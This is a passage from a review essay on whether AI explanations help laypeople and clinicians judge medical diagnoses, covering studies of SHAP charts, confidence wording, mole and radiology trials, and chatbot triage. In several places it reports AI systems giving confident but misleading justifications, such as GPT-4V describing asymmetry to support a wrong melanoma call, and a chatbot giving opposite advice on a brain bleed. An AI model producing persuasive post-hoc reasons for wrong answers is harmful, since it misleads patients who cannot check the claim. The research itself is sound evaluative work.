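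The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either migraine (p = 0.65) or arteritis (p = 0.09). The explanation was only one sentence in a three-minute conversation, which may have been too little to affect trust. But participants felt that they understood the migraine diagnosis better than the arteritis one, both with the counterfactual (p = 0.03) and with no explanation (p = 0.002). The difference without an explanation suggests that they were drawing on what they already knew about migraine.

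The arteritis counterfactual explained why the diagnosis wasn't migraine, but a worried patient might have been thinking of a stroke. Of the 195 people who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease, and their comments were split evenly between the two diagnoses. This is some direct evidence that laypeople want to hear about alternatives, especially dangerous ones the system has considered and rejected.

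The effect of knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of fear. The researchers assumed that people knew more about migraine because it is common, but about 70% of those shown the migraine diagnosis also considered the disease "not very serious", compared with 10% for arteritis. None of the participants was seeking a diagnosis, so real patients might react differently.

### Seeing more than the explanation contains

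Understanding an explanation includes knowing what can't be inferred from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of diseases such as diabetes. For each kind, they judged one statement the explanation could settle and one it couldn't, and they could answer "cannot infer".

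For statements that the explanations gave enough information to judge, accuracy was 85% with a map of how two features affect the prediction, 68% with a chart of each feature's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with a display of the whole model.

They did much worse on the statements they couldn't judge from the explanation. Even with counterfactuals, which produced the best result, only 39% recognised that the explanation didn't contain the answer. People chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times in eight questions, although it was correct four times. Many assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. With the importance chart, they inferred whether a feature had raised or lowered one patient's risk, which a chart of overall importance cannot show. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who avoided it.

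The paper's results only partly support its claim that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. People rated the map and the importance chart as easier to understand than the counterfactual, and they read more into them. But the display of the whole model was hard to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easier formats.

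In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tried to correct such mistakes with a chatbot. They showed 316 people, most of them non-technical, an AI's scores for applicants who wanted a higher credit card limit. About half saw SHAP charts. They practised on two applicants, then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot's help.

A SHAP chart can show which two features contributed most to a score, but not whether the score would rise if one of them increased. The correct answer to questions about such increases was therefore "cannot tell from this explanation".

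| Help during practice | Right on what the SHAP chart shows | Right on what it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A short note about the chart | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| A chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| A chatbot that also provided an explanation that could answer the question | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The full chatbot more than doubled the share of correct answers about the chart's limits. Chatbot users' scores also rose on the questions the chart could answer, whereas simply learning to answer "cannot tell" more often would have lowered them. People took about 16 minutes on average to finish with a chatbot, compared with 10 without one, so extra practice may account for some of the improvement.

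The chatbot greatly improved participants' tested understanding of the chart but did not significantly change their ratings of how easy it was to understand. A developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the improvement. Participants who learned only about the chart's limits rated it as less detailed than participants without a chatbot did, probably because they knew what was missing.

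More than three quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots could not be answered from the displayed explanation. Patients looking at an attribution chart may similarly want to know what they should do, which the chart does not show. More charts may not be enough. In interviews with nine people, access to additional explanations didn't reliably correct a misunderstanding of the first one. People also needed to learn why their original conclusion didn't follow.

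### How people judge a chatbot's confidence

When a chatbot gives no percentage, users have to judge from its wording how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States did this. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions covered school and professional subjects, and the short-answer questions were trivia.

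The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The table shows how well each separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) when people saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
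| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers received little of it. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers included questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right, and people used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better.

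In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. However, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study of 100 people in which larger explanations reduced satisfaction and affected response times. Readers may therefore be less satisfied with a long explanation and still take its length as a sign of accuracy.

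The wording strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". This suggests a simple remedy, which is to choose the phrase according to the model's internal confidence. If the cut-offs were 40% and 70%, for example, an answer with 55% confidence would begin "I am somewhat sure".

Steyvers and colleagues simulated this remedy by analysing only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although they were still generally less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. No participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the effect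 over a whole conversation remains untested.

Instructing a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. When GPT-3.5 was told to express doubt while answering a question about two carts that collide and stick together, it suggested that the carts might not move in the same direction, which is impossible while they are joined. A medical chatbot could likewise invent a reason to doubt a correct diagnosis. Adding a fixed phrase expressing doubt to an unchanged explanation would avoid this.

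Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old, and more recent tests have focused on the models rather than their readers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) examined the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a high figure mainly reflected which model the user had asked.

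That was a narrow task, and GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence was considerably more informative on medical questions. But both results matter for matched wording, because if people respond strongly to "I am sure", the phrase helps them only when the model's confidence is informative.

### Numbers, pictures and literacy

Steyvers and colleagues showed that readers put three confidence phrases in the right order, but a patient may need to know how much more likely one disease is than another. Phrases are too imprecise for this, since two people can attach different probabilities to "somewhat sure". A percentage is exact, but the QCancer results show that people can read one without knowing what it refers to.

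A probability can also be expressed as a number of people. Alam and Mueller describe Ada, a symptom-checking app that reports how many out of 10 people with similar symptoms might have a condition. An icon array shows such a number as a grid of figures, some of them coloured. For Joyce Acorn's 31.90% risk, 32 of 100 figures would be coloured. This makes it clear that the percentage refers to people with a similar record, but it doesn't explain which findings raised the risk. None of the experiments described here compared icon arrays with percentages or phrases, so they don't show which format patients understand best.

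The studies also do not establish how numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, affects how people read these explanations. In the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, people with more education better understood both what an explanation showed and what it left out. Surprisingly, people who scored higher on a short test of graph literacy did slightly worse at understanding what the explanations showed (a correlation of −0.20). This is a weak reason to doubt that graph-reading skills help, because the test had only four questions and two of the four explanation types were not ordinary graphs.

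Most of these participants were volunteers on online research platforms or university students, and they had to read detailed instructions to take part. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* notes that one in seven people in the UK is functionally illiterate and would struggle to read a medicine label. Patients in general therefore probably understand these explanations less well than the experiments suggest.

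## Do explanations help non-specialists judge whether the AI is right?

How accurately people read a chart does not determine whether they make a good decision with it, since they may read it correctly and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers therefore test whether explanations improve decisions by having people diagnose cases with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong.

A prediction influences people even without an explanation, so the fair comparison is between people who see both and people who see only the prediction. A useful explanation raises accuracy when the AI is right without lowering it further when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy can hide a failure on this test. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the average effect of its help is

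$$\text{average change} = a \times (\text{change when the AI is right}) + (1-a) \times (\text{change when the AI is wrong})$$

An explanation that only makes people copy the AI more often will generally raise their average accuracy if the AI is more accurate than they are, even though it hasn't helped anyone notice a mistake.

### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this on 623 people without medical training. Each participant judged from photographs whether each of 12 skin spots was a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

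Every participant saw the AI's predictions in one of four displays, assigned at random. One display gave only the prediction and the model's confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar past cases with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. Participants' accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

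| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

None of the three explanations helped non-specialists judge whether the AI was right. Displays that raised users' accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy significantly more when they came with written explanations than when they were shown alone (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays.

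The written explanations had the highest average accuracy because the AI was right on about five in six spots. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the explanations would lower average accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

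The average also gives equal weight to missed melanomas and false alarms. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the spots were melanomas, the overall rise of 6.1 points implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

GPT-4V explained a separate classifier's predictions, even when they were wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely made up a sign of disease but often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. A layperson who reads that a spot is asymmetrical and then looks at it will probably see some asymmetry.

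Participants also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the text. When the AI was right, the advantage of text over heatmaps and similar cases was most noticeable among explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor. When the AI was wrong, the text also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

The study has important limits. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, from a pool of 82 photographs, so a few especially misleading spots could have strongly affected the results. The instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and a newer model with different instructions might sound less certain. Participants knew nothing about the patients, whereas someone checking a spot on their own arm knows whether it has changed.

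### Do doctors resist wrong advice?

In the same study, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, listing up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. Written explanations brought the smallest gain (17.7 points), though the difference from showing the prediction alone could have been due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

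In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article by Zewe, the study's lead author suggests a reason for this difference. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Accuracy that starts at about one in nine can't fall far. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway is wrong whether or not they copy the AI's mistake, so copying and resisting could produce the same score.

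A more useful comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations improved the match between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy. Expertise therefore probably gives some protection, but the study can't show how much better physicians would have resisted the errors that misled the public, because the public and the physicians did different tasks.

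### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A trial with specialists had a more encouraging result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. Three other groups received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

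| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

The last column gives a range where the rate depended on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, it shows how often radiologists chose the first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong.

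One objection is that the step-by-step advice was right more often. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly in that format, 15 without an explanation, and 13 with the list, counting only its first choice. Radiologists who copied its answers would therefore have done best with the step-by-step version.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still performed better. They then kept only the cases in which the advice was correct in every format or wrong in every format, and found no significant benefit, with accuracy of 94.0% for step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% for the list. They point out that this second check excludes the cases where the advice could have made the most difference. That is a fair point, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

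The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians detect errors. The last column offers little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They also followed correct diagnoses at least 90% of the time even when the reasoning contained mistakes, so they don't seem to have relied much on checking each step.

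The list's poor result matters for anyone who wants to show patients alternative diagnoses. The researchers suggest that readers take the five named diseases for a complete set and stop thinking of others. But the list's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and some of those errors may have been harder to detect than the errors in the other formats.

There is good reason to doubt that patients would benefit as the radiologists did. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and could check a claim about a mass in the liver against the scan in front of them. A patient can judge only whether the claim sounds reasonable. In the mole study, written reasons made laypeople more likely to follow wrong predictions. Even among the radiologists, no group was as accurate as GPT-4 alone.

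Written explanations alone also led people with medical training to over-rely on the AI in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of help. Text combined with a heatmap was the most useful format. Explanations did harm when they were much better or worse than the diagnosis, as when a correct diagnosis came with a largely incorrect explanation. The heatmap may have helped because a trained reader can check whether the text describes the highlighted area, which a patient usually can't do on an X-ray.

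### Deliberately misleading explanations

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested how far a wrong explanation can steer people who have some knowledge but little experience. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not begun their main clinical training, to three equal groups. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, one group with no explanation, one with correct AI explanations and one with misleading ones. The misleading explanations often started from accurate facts and drew a false conclusion.

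Solan (2026), in *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports the main figures.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading option | Average confidence (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the wrong option that the explanation promoted (70% of the 91% that were wrong), compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence by about the same amount, so their confidence did not indicate which kind they had received.

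The small benefit of correct explanations is puzzling. Students who followed false arguments so readily should also have followed true ones, if both pointed equally clearly to an answer. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that wrong explanations can do harm than that correct ones help little. It also probably overstates the everyday danger, as its researchers acknowledge, because real explanations are rarely all correct or all wrong. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) add in their editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that the students faced an artificial test without a supervisor to question the AI's reasoning.

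### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

Patients who consult a chatbot have to both describe their problem and judge the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied both steps in a trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined having one of ten medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

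When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, the models named one in 66–73% of cases, but fewer than 34.5% of these participants' final answers included one. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times theirs. All groups chose the right action about equally often, and most of their choices were wrong.

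Some of the loss came from people leaving out important details. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. The models could also give very different answers to similar messages. Two people gave similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

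The rest of the loss came from choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. They had the chatbots' reasons available and could ask for more, but if they had been good at recognising the right suggestions, the second percentage would have been much higher than the first.

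These models are now old, but a co-author of the trial says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. More medical knowledge alone would not solve them, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 19 of 20 cases when given the full description. A model that asked better questions might help more. The trial's participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully.

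An app with pictures produced a clearer benefit. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) summarises a Google study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which 2,345 people researched skin problems as if the problems were their own. One group used its normal search tools. Another saw three to seven possible conditions from an AI, with textbook images and information about each. A third saw the same display with a list from dermatologists instead.

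With ordinary searches, 8% of participants named the condition correctly, compared with 23% with the AI's list and 36% with the dermatologists' list. Both lists helped a lot, but nearly two thirds of participants still didn't name the right condition with the dermatologists' list.

The benefit barely extended to decisions about what to do next. About 60% of the control group chose the right next step, such as using a home remedy or booking an urgent appointment. The AI's list made no significant difference, and the dermatologists' list raised the figure to only about 63%. Among people with the AI's list, 30% chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would, compared with 27% of the control group. The information described each disease in general rather than the severity of the case, which may be why naming the disease didn't help people decide how quickly to act.

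Google's researchers also tested an app with 110 people who had skin problems and saw a clinician immediately afterwards. Participants relied heavily on matching the textbook pictures to their skin. The clinicians found the app helpful in 92% of cases, partly because they and the patient could look at it together. This suggests that an explanation can also give patients something to discuss with a doctor who can correct it.

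### Judging the case first

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomizing the order. Some participants judged each case without the AI's prediction and then saw it, while others saw the prediction from the start and later judged the case again with it hidden.

The researchers recommend judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it early seemed to make people more deferential. They counted participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Among the public, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 percentage points, which occurred with written explanations. Final accuracy did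 not depend on the order in either group.

This measure of deference is also crude. In the mole task, participants counted as deferential if they answered incorrectly on both of the cases the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 60% of the time would have a 16% chance of doing that. Unskilled people would therefore look more deferential than skilled ones even if nobody copied the AI. This weakens the study's finding that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), which the researchers take as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

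Advice may also help less if people wait to see it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. People who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice as well as bad. For a patient, writing down a first impression before opening a chatbot is easy and probably harmless, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak.

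### Confidence figures, warnings and reflection

A confidence score for each case could in principle help people judge when to doubt the AI. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 radiologists, oncologists and other breast care professionals diagnosed ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. Low confidence scores made them trust the AI less, agree with it less often and take longer over the diagnosis. High scores increased trust but led to over-reliance, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. The sample was small, and everyone went through the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

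People respond to confidence figures, so the figures need to be accurate. An overconfident chatbot can easily show 95% beside a wrong diagnosis, which may leave a patient worse off than seeing no number. In the mole study, even the simplest display included the model's confidence, yet wrong predictions still lowered participants' scores by 14.6 points. Wording that matches a model's internal confidence has improved people's estimates of whether an answer is right, but only in a simulation of this remedy.

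General warnings are easier to provide, but the evidence on them is mixed. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which this disclaimer did not work with medical students. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified invented tissue samples as positive or negative for a made-up disease, and warnings about the AI's errors reduced how much of its bias they took on. An error rate may be more useful than a general disclaimer because people can use it to judge how much to doubt the AI, though not which answers to doubt.

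In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, the mole study's lead author argues more specifically that a health AI should sometimes tell the user, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." This warning would help only if the system could identify its doubtful answers, so it depends on discrimination, as a confidence percentage does.

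Prompting people to reflect on their trust has done little by itself. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read patients' histories and an AI's lists of possible diagnoses. Those who went through a step meant to adjust their trust in the AI were no more accurate than the others, and they overestimated its accuracy by about 30%. The researchers note that the step did not show physicians whether they trusted the AI too much. A patient who pauses to ask "Do I believe this?" has the same problem, unless the pause leads to a check such as a second opinion or a new conversation without the original hint.

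### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller has proposed a larger change that he calls evaluative AI. The user considers several options, and the system gives evidence for and against each without recommending one. For the spot on the arm, it might report that the recent change supports melanoma over a mole and that the 8-millimetre width fits both equally well.

This design is attractive because it gives users no answer to copy. None of the trials above tested it with patients, but some of their displays included parts of it. The list of five diagnoses in the radiology trial gave reasons for and against the candidates, but radiologists still followed its first choice too often. Ranking the list also made it a recommendation, so an unranked version might have worked differently. The similar cases in the mole study all had the diagnosis the AI had predicted, so participants saw evidence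 for only one side. An evaluative version would show the most similar melanomas beside the most similar moles.

The main objection to hiding the AI's prediction is that many patients can't weigh the evidence. Laypeople in the mole study were right 69.7% of the time on their own, and would have been right 83.3% of the time had they copied every prediction. Hiding the prediction would protect them from the AI's mistakes but could deprive them of many more correct answers. Prediction sets, which narrow the options without choosing one, improved the public's accuracy in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, but only on everyday tasks.

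In a less drastic version that Zewe describes, users give their own diagnosis first, and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. A patient who was sure a spot was a mole would learn that it could also be melanoma, and one who feared melanoma would learn about harmless alternatives. This would give patients useful questions for a doctor but leave the hardest part, choosing between the possibilities, to someone trained to do it.
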